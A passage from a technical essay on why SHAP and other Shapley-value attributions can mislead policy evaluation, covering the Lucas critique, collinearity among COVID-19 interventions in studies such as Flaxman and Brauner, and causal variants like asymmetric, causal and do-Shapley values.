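Whether the model is retrained matters most when other inputs reveal the policy. In the earlier example, where the government sets P(t) = 0.3 Y(t) + e(t), last week's outcome shows almost exactly what the policy was if e is tiny. Removing P and retraining the model then barely reduces its accuracy. But shuffling P without retraining raises the mean squared error of a model with the correct coefficients by about 24%. The policy's effect is the same in both calculations. Makansi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the loss of accuracy from excluding a variable can be a poor measure of its causal strength, and that randomising the variable is better.

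One study applied Shapley values to models that predict where people will walk. It divided the models' accuracy, rather than their predictions, among the inputs, which brings the method closer to a Granger test. On three standard datasets, a person's own past path was by far the most important input, and other people nearby contributed almost nothing. Other players did matter in basketball data, where removing them raised one model's average error from 4.86 to 6.62.

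Makansi and colleagues warn that a low score does not show that an influence is absent, since the model may have failed to learn it. The lagged outcome may also explain the low score for the walkers. Someone who has started to step around another person has already changed course, so the recent path may reflect much of the other person's influence.

### The Lucas critique

Even if an analyst overcomes all these problems and correctly models how the economy behaved under past policy, the model may still give wrong answers about a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He granted that the large economic models of the time forecast well, and he expected them to improve. But he argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to how well it can evaluate policy.

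*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) quotes Lucas on two ways a new policy rule changes the system. One is by changing how the policy variable itself behaves. Under the rule P(t) = 0.3 Y(t) + e(t), a model that forecasts Y from its own past learns a coefficient of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the government stops responding to the outcome, the correct coefficient becomes 0.8, and the model's forecasts are wrong even though no household or firm has changed its behavior.

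The other is that people change their decisions because they expect policy to change. Then even the 0.8 and the −1 in the original equation may change. Lucas's example is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. A permanent credit makes a machine cheaper to buy but also lowers its resale value, because next year's buyers will get the credit too. If the credit is about to expire, a company can buy a machine cheaply now that will be worth the full price next year. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts one year on average, with five-year gaps, would encourage about 4.5 times as much investment as standard estimates implied, because those estimates were based on a permanent credit. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if companies took longer to adjust.

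Lucas made a similar point about inflation and output. In his model, companies produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

output = normal output + a × (inflation − expected inflation)

While expected inflation stays at 2%, the data show that each extra percentage point of inflation brings *a* units of extra output. A forecasting model can learn this relationship correctly, and SHAP can describe it correctly. But if the government permanently raises inflation to 5%, companies come to expect 5% and the extra output disappears.

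A more sophisticated learning algorithm does not solve this problem. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that Lucas was already criticising dynamic models, and that acting on a model can undermine the facts it was built on.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested the problem in simulated economies, where the correct answer under a new policy is known. Xu trained five kinds of model, from a linear regression to a transformer, on data from one policy rule and then changed the rule. Under the old rule, the errors were between 0.004 and 0.08, scaled by the variables' usual variation. In one economy, a new rule for government spending raised them to between 0.69 and 2.9, with the transformer doing worst. In three others, the new rules kept the economy within the range covered by the training data, and the errors were only 0.16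 to 0.28. The errors therefore grew most when the new rule led to conditions missing from the training data.

Training the models on simulated data from many policy rules cut the errors in the spending example at least eightfold. But Xu notes that those data covered the rule used in the test, and they also came from the same equations used to calculate the correct answers. A real government has no data on rules it has never tried, and any simulation it uses may be wrong.

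*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) explains that how much the critique matters depends on whether people see a policy action as a variation within the existing regime or as a new regime. A small, unexpected change in interest rates, for example, may not change anyone's view of how the central bank behaves. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites this argument to support trusting historical estimates when the proposed change is modest, but acknowledges that its own method is still open to the critique.

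Some evidence also suggests that the problem can be minor. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018) used data from Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. Machine-learning models predicted new data better than an earlier economic model of families' decisions, and the paper concludes that the Lucas critique may not matter much for policies of this kind. But the data came from a social experiment, and a family deciding whether to send a child to school has less reason to predict what the government will do next than a company deciding when to buy a machine.

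## Policies introduced at the same time

An analyst could be unable to tell which of two policies worked even after recording every confounder and keeping every mediator out of the model. Eleven European countries introduced their main measures against COVID-19 between 2 and 29 March 2020, often only days apart. If R then fell, the records may show that the measures worked as a group, but they contain little information about any one measure because the measures are so strongly correlated, a problem called collinearity.

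Collinearity and confounding need different remedies. When a confounder is missing, the estimate converges to the wrong value as the data grow. An estimate affected only by collinearity is right on average but imprecise, and more data make it more precise unless the policies coincide perfectly, in which case no amount of data can separate them. Dropping one of two correlated policies from the model doesn't solve the problem, because if the dropped policy had an effect, the omitted-variable formula applies and the estimate for the remaining policy includes part of that effect.

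### Two policies that always coincide

Suppose policies A and B are both in force in the same half of a dataset's rows, and R is 0.4 lower in those rows. A linear model adds an effect for A and an effect for B. Because the two columns are identical, its predictions depend only on the sum of these effects, so any two effects that add up to −0.4 fit the data equally well.

| Model's effect of A | Model's effect of B | Mean absolute SHAP of A | Mean absolute SHAP of B |
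| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These are marginal SHAP values, and each pair correctly describes its own model. But the four models make identical predictions as long as governments introduce A and B together, so they all have the same test accuracy, including the last, in which B appears to do harm.

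Conditional SHAP values give A and B 0.1 each in all four models, because anyone who knows that A is in force also knows that B is. The Shapley rule would produce the same equal split if B had no effect, so the agreement across models is not evidence about the policies. Removing one policy and retraining the model doesn't solve the problem, because the new model assigns the whole effect to the other policy, and whichever policy was removed looks unnecessary.

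### Two policies that usually coincide

Real policies seldom coincide perfectly, so the question becomes how much information the exceptions provide. In a linear regression on A and B, the variance of A's estimated effect is

σ² / (n Var(A)) × 1 / (1 − r²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of independent rows and r is the correlation between A and B. The last factor, called the variance inflation factor, is 3.4 when r is 0.84 and 10.3 when r is 0.95. At a correlation of 0.95, an analyst therefore needs about ten times as many rows to estimate A's effect as precisely as with uncorrelated policies. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the factor, or 1.8 when r is 0.84 and 3.2 when r is 0.95.

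The variance of the estimate of the two effects added together changes with r quite differently from the variance of the estimate of either effect alone. In this table, A and B have the same variance, and the unit is the variance of the estimate of a single effect when r is 0.

| Correlation r | Variance of each effect | Variance of the combined effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
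| 0.84 | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 1.01 |

As the correlation rises, the separate effects become harder to estimate and the combined effect becomes easier, because the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −r. If chance makes A look more effective than it is, it makes B look less effective, and the errors largely cancel in the sum.

With more than two policies, r² is the share of the variation in A that all the other inputs together can explain. That share can be high even if no single pair is strongly correlated. There can also be far fewer independent rows than rows in the file, since a month of daily records in which no policy changed adds little information. Fan and colleagues used the number of days since each measure began as inputs, so within any one place the counts for all active measures rose together.

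### How the fitting method divides the credit

Forecasters often use methods that produce one split even when the data don't determine it. Lasso regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For the identical policies above, that sum is 0.4 whether A gets all the credit, B gets it all or they share it equally, so the penalty doesn't favor any of these splits, and the result depends on details of the software. When the columns are only nearly identical, noise usually makes one of them appear slightly more predictive, and lasso often keeps only that one.

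Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients instead. That sum is 0.16 if one policy gets all the credit and 0.08 if they share it, so ridge divides the credit equally. It leans the same way when the policies are distinguishable. Suppose A and B both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with a correlation of 0.95, and that A lowers the outcome by 0.4 per unit while B does nothing. If ridge minimizes

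mean squared error + 0.1 × (a² + b²)

where a and b are the two coefficients, then even with unlimited data it estimates −0.26 for A and −0.12 for B. The useless policy gets almost a third of the credit.

At each split, a boosted tree uses the input that reduces the error most. Two identical columns tie, so the program breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the column that comes first in the file. Reordering the columns could then move the credit from one policy to the other. Some analysts let each tree use only a random selection of the inputs, which spreads the credit more widely. With either method, SHAP values reflect the resulting division of credit.

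### Models that are almost equally accurate

Fisher and colleagues measure the range of reliance on a feature across similarly accurate models, which suits this problem well. They call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

The same idea works for SHAP. In the ridge example, suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and consider every linear model whose mean squared error is at most 1% above the minimum. A's coefficient in these models can differ from its true value by up to

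√(0.01 / (1 − r²))

which contains the variance inflation factor again. It equals 0.10 if the policies are uncorrelated and 0.32 if r is 0.95. If the inputs are normally distributed, the mean absolute SHAP values have these ranges:

| Correlation r | Range for A, which works | Range for B, which does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.24 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 to 0.57 | 0 to 0.26 |

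When the policies are uncorrelated, A ranks above B in every model in the set. At a correlation of 0.95, the set includes a model with coefficients of −0.08 for A and −0.30 for B. This model ranks B, the useless policy, well above A, and is only 1% less accurate than the best-fitting model. An analyst who reported only the best-fitting model would leave out this reversal.

However, a narrow range does not rule out confounding, because every model in the set may omit the same confounder. The range also covers only the type of model the analyst considered, and it depends on the chosen tolerance of 1%.

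### Nine measures in Nigeria

*Machine learning insights on the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19* (Oyebola, Ligali and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures in Nigeria, using daily data from January 2020 to December 2022. It codes each measure by strictness. For example, workplace closures run from 0 for no measures to 3 for closures at all levels. Event bans had a correlation of 0.84 with workplace closures and 0.81 with stay-at-home rules. The first correlation alone implies a variance inflation factor of 3.4, and adding the other measures to the regression cannot lower it.

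The researchers fitted one linear regression to new cases and another to deaths. Each extra level of workplace closure was associated with about 150 fewer cases a day but 1.46 more deaths. Public transport closures had negative coefficients in both regressions, −167 for cases and −2.43 for deaths. The researchers warn that correlation does not imply causation and call their assessment preliminary. But they also interpret larger coefficients as stronger effects, and in their conclusion they offer policymakers "the relative effectiveness of various interventions".

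Closing workplaces is unlikely to have both prevented infections and caused deaths. Collinearity could give the two coefficients opposite signs, because small differences between the outcomes can change how the estimated effect is divided between workplace closures and the measures that accompanied them. Confounding could also do this if workplaces tended to be closed when many people were dying. Both workplace coefficients have p-values of 0.01, but these overstate the evidence because the researchers had smoothed the daily figures and consecutive days in a single country are far from independent.

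Even the order of the coefficients depends on how the policies were coded. Transport closures, which rank first per level, had two levels above zero, while workplace closures had three. If the regression used these codes unchanged, a full transport closure was associated with about 333 fewer cases a day and a full workplace closure with about 450 fewer, so workplace closures rank first at full strength.

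### Lockdown in eleven European countries

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) inferred infections from deaths in the eleven countries mentioned above. In their model, R changes only on the days when a government introduces a measure. Each measure reduces R by the same proportion in every country, except that the effect of the last measure each country introduced, usually lockdown, can vary somewhat by country.

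By 4 May, the estimated R had fallen from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, a reduction of 82%. The model attributed an 81% reduction to lockdown, with a 95% credible interval of 75% to 87%. Flaxman and colleagues described the individual effects of the other measures as "not identifiable" from the data, because governments had introduced them so close together. Those measures may still have reduced transmission.

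Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, doubts that the data singled out lockdown either. So many measures came in quick succession that the data don't fully determine the model's estimates for the weeks before lockdown. The estimates therefore depend on the prior, the assumptions that a Bayesian model combines with the data. This prior favors a few large changes in R over several small ones, so the model, like lasso, tends to attribute most of the effect to a few measures.

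When Wood refitted the model to deaths in English hospitals, with a smooth curve for R in place of the steps, R fell below 1 before the full UK lockdown of 24 March. In a separate analysis without Flaxman and colleagues' model, fatal infections in Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, began to decline only a day or two after those in the UK. R appears to have fallen further after the UK lockdown began, so Wood does not conclude that lockdown was useless.

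A smooth curve is also an assumption, and Wood tested how it affects the estimated timing of the peak. In a simulated epidemic, infections doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped at once to a fifth of their peak. The smooth method placed the peak two or three days before lockdown, when it was one day before. Allowing a sudden drop on the date of lockdown caused a worse problem, because the model then estimated a large drop even in data simulated without one. It still estimated a drop when Wood moved the date. A large estimated effect on a particular day can therefore result from allowing the model to jump on that day.

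The estimated effect of a lockdown also depends on what the word covers. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, points out that lockdown came last everywhere except Sweden, while the earlier measures stayed in force, so people experienced it as part of a combination. This makes its separate contribution hard to define and even harder to estimate. Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, add that Flaxman and colleagues' lockdown included bans on small gatherings, closures of shops and restaurants, and stay-at-home orders. Studies that treat these as separate measures find a much smaller effect for the stay-at-home order.

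### What a stay-at-home order added

One of those studies is by Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*. They extended Flaxman and colleagues' model to 41 countries and to both cases and deaths. Each measure in force multiplies R by a factor:

R = R₀ × exp(−α₁x₁) × exp(−α₂x₂) × …

R₀ is the country's R without any measures, xᵢ is 1 when measure i is in force and 0 otherwise, and αᵢ is the strength of that measure's effect, which can vary between countries.

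| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The 13% and Flaxman and colleagues' 81% mostly measure different things. If "lockdown" means the gathering limit, the business closures and the order together, the figures in the table imply that R falls to 0.58 × 0.73 × 0.87 = 0.37 of its previous value, a reduction of 63%. With schools and universities closed as well, the reduction is 77%, close to the fall that Flaxman and colleagues found for all measures combined. The two studies therefore differ mainly in how they divide the total among the measures.

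Brauner and colleagues argue that their data varied enough to separate the effects of the individual measures. For an average pair of measures, the data contained 504 days, summed over all countries, when one was in force without the other. The lowest figure was 148, for limiting gatherings to 1,000 people and limiting them to 100. The estimated effect of the 1,000-person limit also varied the most when they changed the model or the data. These totals are less informative than they seem, because a hundred days may come from a few countries that each waited several weeks between the two measures.

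### School closures

The same study could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities. Most countries did both on the same day or in close succession, and only Iceland and Sweden closed universities but not schools. Brauner and colleagues therefore reported one joint effect. They suggest that other studies reporting an effect of "school closures" probably have the same problem if they did not record university closures. The estimates for schools in those studies would include any effect of closing universities.

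*Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimated R for each week in 3,035 US counties up to early July 2020. School closure had the strongest association with R of any measure, a 37% reduction (95% confidence interval 33% to 40%). But all the school closures in the data began in only three different weeks, and the estimated effect disappeared when the week of the year was added to the model.

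The narrow confidence interval does not reflect this, because its calculation assumes that the week itself had no effect. Anything else that changed nationwide in mid-March, such as people's fear of the virus, could account for some or all of the 37%. Yang and colleagues found that neither of two such events, declarations of a state of emergency and new federal guidelines, fully explained the fall in R, but they could not check everything that happened in those weeks.

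They also refitted the model after dropping one measure at a time. Dropping school closure changed the other estimates most. For example, the estimated reduction from banning visits to nursing homes became 6.5% larger. This kind of check shows which measures' estimates depend on each other, but not how much of the reduction each measure caused. If policies A and B have the same variance, dropping B changes A's coefficient by B's coefficient times the correlation between the two policies. The change is therefore small if the policies are nearly uncorrelated or if B's estimated effect is small, and that estimate may itself be wrong.

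A lasso version of the model kept school closure more consistently than any other measure as the penalty increased. The week of the year was not among the inputs, so lasso could not have selected it instead. The result is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Changing the model and changing the data

If the data barely distinguish two measures, small decisions by the analyst should change how much of the effect is attributed to each. Banholzer and colleagues studied seven measures in 20 Western countries and found that the estimated effects were negatively associated, as the variance formula predicts, so part of one measure's effect could have been attributed to another. They then swapped models and data between their study and that of Brauner and colleagues. The table gives the estimated percentage reduction in transmission.

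| Measure | Model | Brauner data | Banholzer data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School closure | Brauner | 38 | 7 |
| School closure | Banholzer | 23 | 17 |
| Stay-at-home order | Brauner | 13 | 5 |
| Stay-at-home order | Banholzer | 12 | 4 |

The estimate for school closure ranges from 7% to 38%, mostly because of differences in the data, although the uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap. The two datasets covered different countries, and "school closure" meant schools and universities in one and primary schools in the other. Banholzer and colleagues concluded that the choice of countries and definitions mattered more than the details of the model. Stay-at-home orders had a small effect in all four combinations, which makes that finding more credible than any single estimate for schools.

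In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), a team that includes Brauner, varied the structure of the model more widely. They compared eight versions, including Flaxman and colleagues' model. In some versions, the effects of measures were added together instead of multiplied, or differed between countries. The researchers tested how well each version predicted data from six countries that were not used to fit it, and how much its estimates changed when they left out a measure or added new ones.

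Two versions, including Flaxman and colleagues', did not allow for random variation in transmission. They did worse on both tests, and the team dropped them. The main patterns were stable across the other six versions and more than 600 variations in settings and data. Closing schools and universities together tended to be among the most effective measures, stay-at-home orders had a modest effect, and stricter limits on gatherings had a larger effect than looser ones.

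This is useful evidence that the patterns do not come from one arbitrary modelling choice. It is weaker than a test of all eight versions would have been, because versions were kept partly for having stable estimates. All the versions also used the same dates and definitions, and Banholzer and colleagues found that results were most sensitive to these. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their estimates as causal effects.

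They also worked out what such an estimate means if a measure's effect depends on which others are in force. In a simplified version of the model, and taking the effects of the other measures as known, the estimated factor for measure i is

exp(−αᵢ) = (geometric mean of actual R) / (geometric mean of R predicted without i)

with both means taken over the days when measure i was in force. The estimate is therefore an average of the measure's additional effect in the circumstances where governments used it. Suppose an order lowers R by 40% on its own but by only 10% when other measures are already in place, and 90% of the days with an order are of the latter kind. The model then reports a reduction of about 14%. A government with no other measures in force would badly underestimate the order if it relied on that number.

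### Grouping policies

One remedy is to estimate a single combined effect for the policies. Yang and colleagues combined similar state measures that began at about the same time, such as mask mandates for public places and for businesses. When two policies have a correlation of 0.95, the estimate of their combined effect has about a tenth of the variance of the estimate of either separate effect.

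Analysts can group SHAP values too, but they have to add the policies' values in each row before taking absolute values and averaging. In all four models of the identical policies, the values for A and B add up to −0.2 in every row with the policies and +0.2 in every row without them, so the grouped importance is 0.2 in every model. Adding the two mean absolute values instead gives 0.2 for the first three models but 0.4 for the last, because the values for A and B have opposite signs in that model and no longer partly cancel.

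Grouping policies makes an estimate more precise but does not reduce confounding. The calendar week confounded the estimated effect of all the American measures of mid-March together as much as it did the estimate for school closures alone.

### Estimating packages

Another approach treats each combination of measures as a single policy. Yang and colleagues fitted a model with a separate effect for every combination that counties had used, so that measures could strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Its predictions were consistent with those of their main model and of XGBoost. Models can make similar predictions for a combination even if they assign different effects to the measures in it.

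The median R was 0.97 for counties that had closed schools and leisure businesses, banned nursing home visits and ordered people to stay at home. The 95% interval ran from 0.58 to 1.39, so even an estimate for a whole package of policies may not show whether an epidemic would shrink.

Seven measures can form 128 combinations, and governments used only some of them. In Yang and colleagues' data, no county had a stay-at-home order while its schools were open. Estimating the effect of an unused combination requires separate effects and a rule for combining them. Brauner and colleagues calculated in this way that closing schools and universities, closing high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people could probably bring R below 1. Their median estimates give 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58 = 0.97, which is so close to 1 that a small error in the assumption that the effects multiply could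 change the conclusion.

An estimate of a package's combined effect is most useful to a government deciding whether to repeat what others have done. It is much less useful for deciding which measure to lift first, because that depends on each measure's separate effect.

### Finding places that adopted policies in different orders

To estimate the effects of two policies separately, researchers need data from places that had one policy without the other. If every government closes schools first and businesses a month later, researchers can estimate the effect of closing schools and the additional effect of then closing businesses. To estimate the effect of closing businesses while schools stay open, they would need some governments that closed businesses first. Event studies, which follow places before and after they adopt a policy, have the same requirement.

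Introducing two policies a few days apart may not be enough to separate their effects. In Brauner and colleagues' model, the delay from infection to death averages about 22 days and varies from person to person. Two policies introduced three days apart therefore produce almost the same pattern in daily deaths, even though their columns in the dataset differ.

The contrast may also come from only a few places. Flaxman and colleagues explain that their model needs a signal about a measure from only one country, which it then applies to all the others. Banholzer and colleagues, who studied 20 countries, found that their results were somewhat sensitive to leaving out Australia, Sweden or Switzerland, which were particularly informative about school closures and bans on large gatherings.

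Relying on such places can replace collinearity with confounding. A government that keeps schools open while its neighbors close them usually has a reason, perhaps fewer infections or a population that is already keeping its distance. If that reason also affects R, using these places to separate the effects of the two policies gives biased estimates of both. The most helpful differences in the order of policies have causes unrelated to the epidemic, such as a school holiday that began a week earlier in one region than in the next.

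## Shapley values that use a causal graph

SHAP treats a lockdown and the resulting fall in mobility as just two correlated columns of data. Several groups of researchers have tried to fix this by adding a causal graph to the Shapley calculation, so that a lockdown can get credit for its effects through mobility. Their methods differ in how much the analyst has to know about the graph, and in whether they explain a model's prediction or the real outcome.

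### Three value functions

A Shapley value depends on the function v(S), the expected result when only the inputs in S are known, and on the orders in which the calculation adds the inputs. With f for the model and Y for the real outcome, the three main proposals use

asymmetric: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

do-Shapley: v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional value function but restrict the orders in which the calculation adds inputs. A known cause must come before its effects, so lockdown is always added before mobility. The analyst has to supply a causal ordering of the inputs, but this ordering can be incomplete.

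Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, allow every order but set the inputs in S instead of observing them. Janzing and colleagues had also used do(), but only to mean changing one column of the model's input while leaving the others as they were. Heskes and colleagues use it to mean changing the real quantity, so imposing a lockdown also lowers the mobility figure that the model receives. The analyst supplies a partial causal ordering of the inputs and, for any that it leaves tied, states whether their correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from each affecting the other.

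Asymmetric and causal Shapley values both explain the model's predictions. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) introduce do-Shapley values, which explain the real outcome instead. These values require a complete causal graph that also marks every pair of variables with a hidden common cause.

### A model that uses only the mediator

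Heskes and colleagues compare the versions on a model with two inputs, both with an average of zero. X1 affects X2, but the model uses only X2:

X2 = aX1 + noise

f = bx₂

Setting X1 to x₁ moves the average of X2 to ax₁, so the expected prediction becomes abx₁. Once X2 is known, the prediction is bx₂ whatever X1 is. X1 therefore contributes abx₁ if it comes before X2 and nothing if it comes after.

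Causal Shapley values average over both feature orders and give X1 abx₁/2. Asymmetric values use only the order that starts with X1, so X1 gets abx₁, its full effect through X2. Marginal values give X1 zero. In all three versions, X2 gets the rest of bx₂.

If X2 instead affects X1 and the correlation stays the same, setting X1 no longer moves X2, and the causal value of X1 falls to zero. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* lists the results for four graphs that all produce the same data. The table gives the share of X1.

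| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 affects X2 | 0 | abx₁/2 | abx₁ | abx₁/2 |
| X2 affects X1 | 0 | abx₁/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden variable affects both | 0 | abx₁/2 | abx₁/2 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | abx₁/2 | abx₁/2 | abx₁/2 |

When a hidden variable affects both inputs, asymmetric values still credit X1, although changing X1 would not change X2 or the prediction. The restriction on orders can't remove this credit because neither input causes the other.

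Asymmetric Shapley values can also change when an analyst adds an arrow to the causal graph that represents no effect. Heskes and colleagues take a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two coins lands heads. When the output is 1, each coin gets a share of 1/4. If the analyst then draws an arrow from the first coin to the second, with an effect of zero, the first coin's share drops to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2.

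The paper's example with real data uses bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Heskes and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on the season, the weather and the long-term trend, and specified in the explanation method that season affects weather. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both at about 13 degrees Celsius, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between the two. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal version for this example, citing psychological research on how people assign causes. But nobody knows the right division for those two days, so the comparison can't show which version is correct.

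### A share is not an effect

Heskes and colleagues write that each contribution "aims to estimate the total effect" of a feature. In the worked example, changing X1 by x₁ has a total effect of abx₁ on the expected prediction, but X1's causal share is half of that.

Suppose a lockdown lowers R by 0.6, entirely through mobility. Half the places in the data have a lockdown, and a correct model predicts R from mobility. The causal Shapley value of lockdown is −0.15 where it is in force and +0.15 elsewhere, a difference of 0.3. The asymmetric Shapley values differ by 0.6, which is the lockdown's true effect.

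The causal share also depends on how many steps the analyst includes in the causal path. Suppose lockdown lowers mobility, mobility lowers the number of contacts, and the model has all three as inputs but uses only contacts. Lockdown now contributes only if it comes before the other two, which happens in a third of the orders. The difference falls to 0.2, although the lockdown works as well as before.

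Asymmetric values don't have this problem, but they do badly when governments respond to events. In the earlier outbreak example, severity Z and strictness P determine the growth of infections Y:

P = Z + noise

Y = Z − P + noise

For a place where severity and strictness are both 2, compared with an average of 0 for each, a model that has learned the second equation predicts 2 − 2 = 0, which is also the average prediction.

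| | Severity Z | Strictness P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal share | +2 | −2 |
| Causal share | +1 | −1 |
| Asymmetric share | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect on Y of raising it from 0 to 2 | 0 | −2 |

When severity is 2, the expected strictness is also 2. The asymmetric calculation adds severity first, so adding strictness afterwards does not change the expected prediction, and a policy that lowered Y by 2 gets no credit. Severity's asymmetric share is correct, because its total effect is zero. Marginal values are correct for the policy but wrong for severity, and causal values are wrong for both.

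The graph in this example is already correct, so a better graph would not fix the problem. Shapley shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. That difference is 0 here, but the two effects add up to −2, so no method whose shares follow this rule can report both effects.

### Explaining the outcome

Jung and colleagues motivate do-Shapley values with the example of a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts, software bugs and other factors contribute to keeping customers. The company has to work out each E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] from records of what happened, which again raises the question of whether these quantities can be identified from such data.

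The data provably determine all the do-Shapley values if no variable is linked to one it directly affects by a hidden common cause or a chain of them. A central bank's interest rate fails this condition if the bank acts on unrecorded expectations that also predict inflation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but in this case the data cannot identify the interest rate's effect on inflation. An analyst who includes the hidden common cause in the graph will get no do-Shapley value for the interest rate, which is better than getting an estimate with the wrong sign.

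The method also requires more than the effect of one policy. Seven measures form 127 non-empty sets, and the data must determine the effect of setting the measures in each set together. A single confounded measure can therefore make the whole calculation impossible, even if the effects of the other six are identifiable.

Jung and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data in which the outcome was 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise. They used three graphs for the relationships among the inputs and gave the estimators the correct graph each time. They measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true do-Shapley ranking, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

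| Graph | Estimated do-Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some hidden common causes | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden common causes | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| Inputs that do not affect each other | 0.93 | 0.52 |

These results show that the estimator can recover do-Shapley values when the graph is right. They also show how misleading conditional values can be, since two of the three rankings were partly or mostly reversed. They don't test whether a do-Shapley value equals the effect of changing an input, and the example with X1 and X2 shows that the two can differ. If Y = bX2 + noise, the calculation is the same as before and X1 again gets half of its effect. Jung and colleagues' axioms include a weaker property, that the shares of any set of inputs should add up to a good approximation of the effect of setting those inputs.

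Each set of inputs can require its own formula and its own fitted models. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, avoid this by training one causal model of the whole system. The analyst supplies the graph, and the software fits an equation for each variable so that the model reproduces the observed data. To estimate the effect of setting some inputs, the software replaces their equations with fixed values and simulates the other variables. If the data and graph determine the effect, any model that follows the graph and fits the data perfectly gives the correct answer.

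In a simulation repeated 30 times with 1,000 observations each, models that reproduced the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a simple linear model did worst. A shortcut saves time by recognising sets of variables that must give the same answer when fixed. For instance, if lockdown works only through mobility, fixing both gives the same answer as fixing mobility alone. In a test with 100 variables, the shortcut cut the running time from about 26 minutes to 21, and the savings were much larger in smaller graphs.

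Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph. One of Jung and colleagues' estimators can converge to the right answer even if one of its two component models is wrong, but Parafita and colleagues' method lacks this protection. A trained causal model will also produce a number even when the effect is unidentifiable, so the analyst must check identification separately, as Parafita and colleagues instruct. They also require overlap for every combination of values, which policy data seldom have.

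Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) show that asymmetric Shapley values can sometimes be calculated exactly in cases where exact calculation is intractable for ordinary SHAP, but faster calculation does not make the causal ordering any more likely to be correct.

### Colliders and the diabetic's breakfast

Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe, who wrote *cc-Shapley*, address a different error. Suppose a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose depends on both:

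glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Here diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes and is statistically independent of it. But glucose is a collider. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to be diabetic, because the meal explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the probability of diabetes.

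Martin and Haufe's remedy is to set the other inputs while still observing the one whose importance they want to measure. The contribution of input j, given the inputs in S, becomes

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

Setting glucose to a value breaks its connection to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The method does not also set X_j, the input being scored, because nothing in this example causes diabetes. If X_j were also set, every input would score zero, including glucose, which is a useful sign of the disease.

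They also simulated 3,000 linear systems with eight inputs and looked at how one input's importance changed when they accounted for a second. When the second was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the first input's coefficient greatly, while setting it left the coefficient almost the same. They inferred the causal graphs from the data with an algorithm that relies on linear relationships and noise that is not normally distributed, both of which the simulated systems had.

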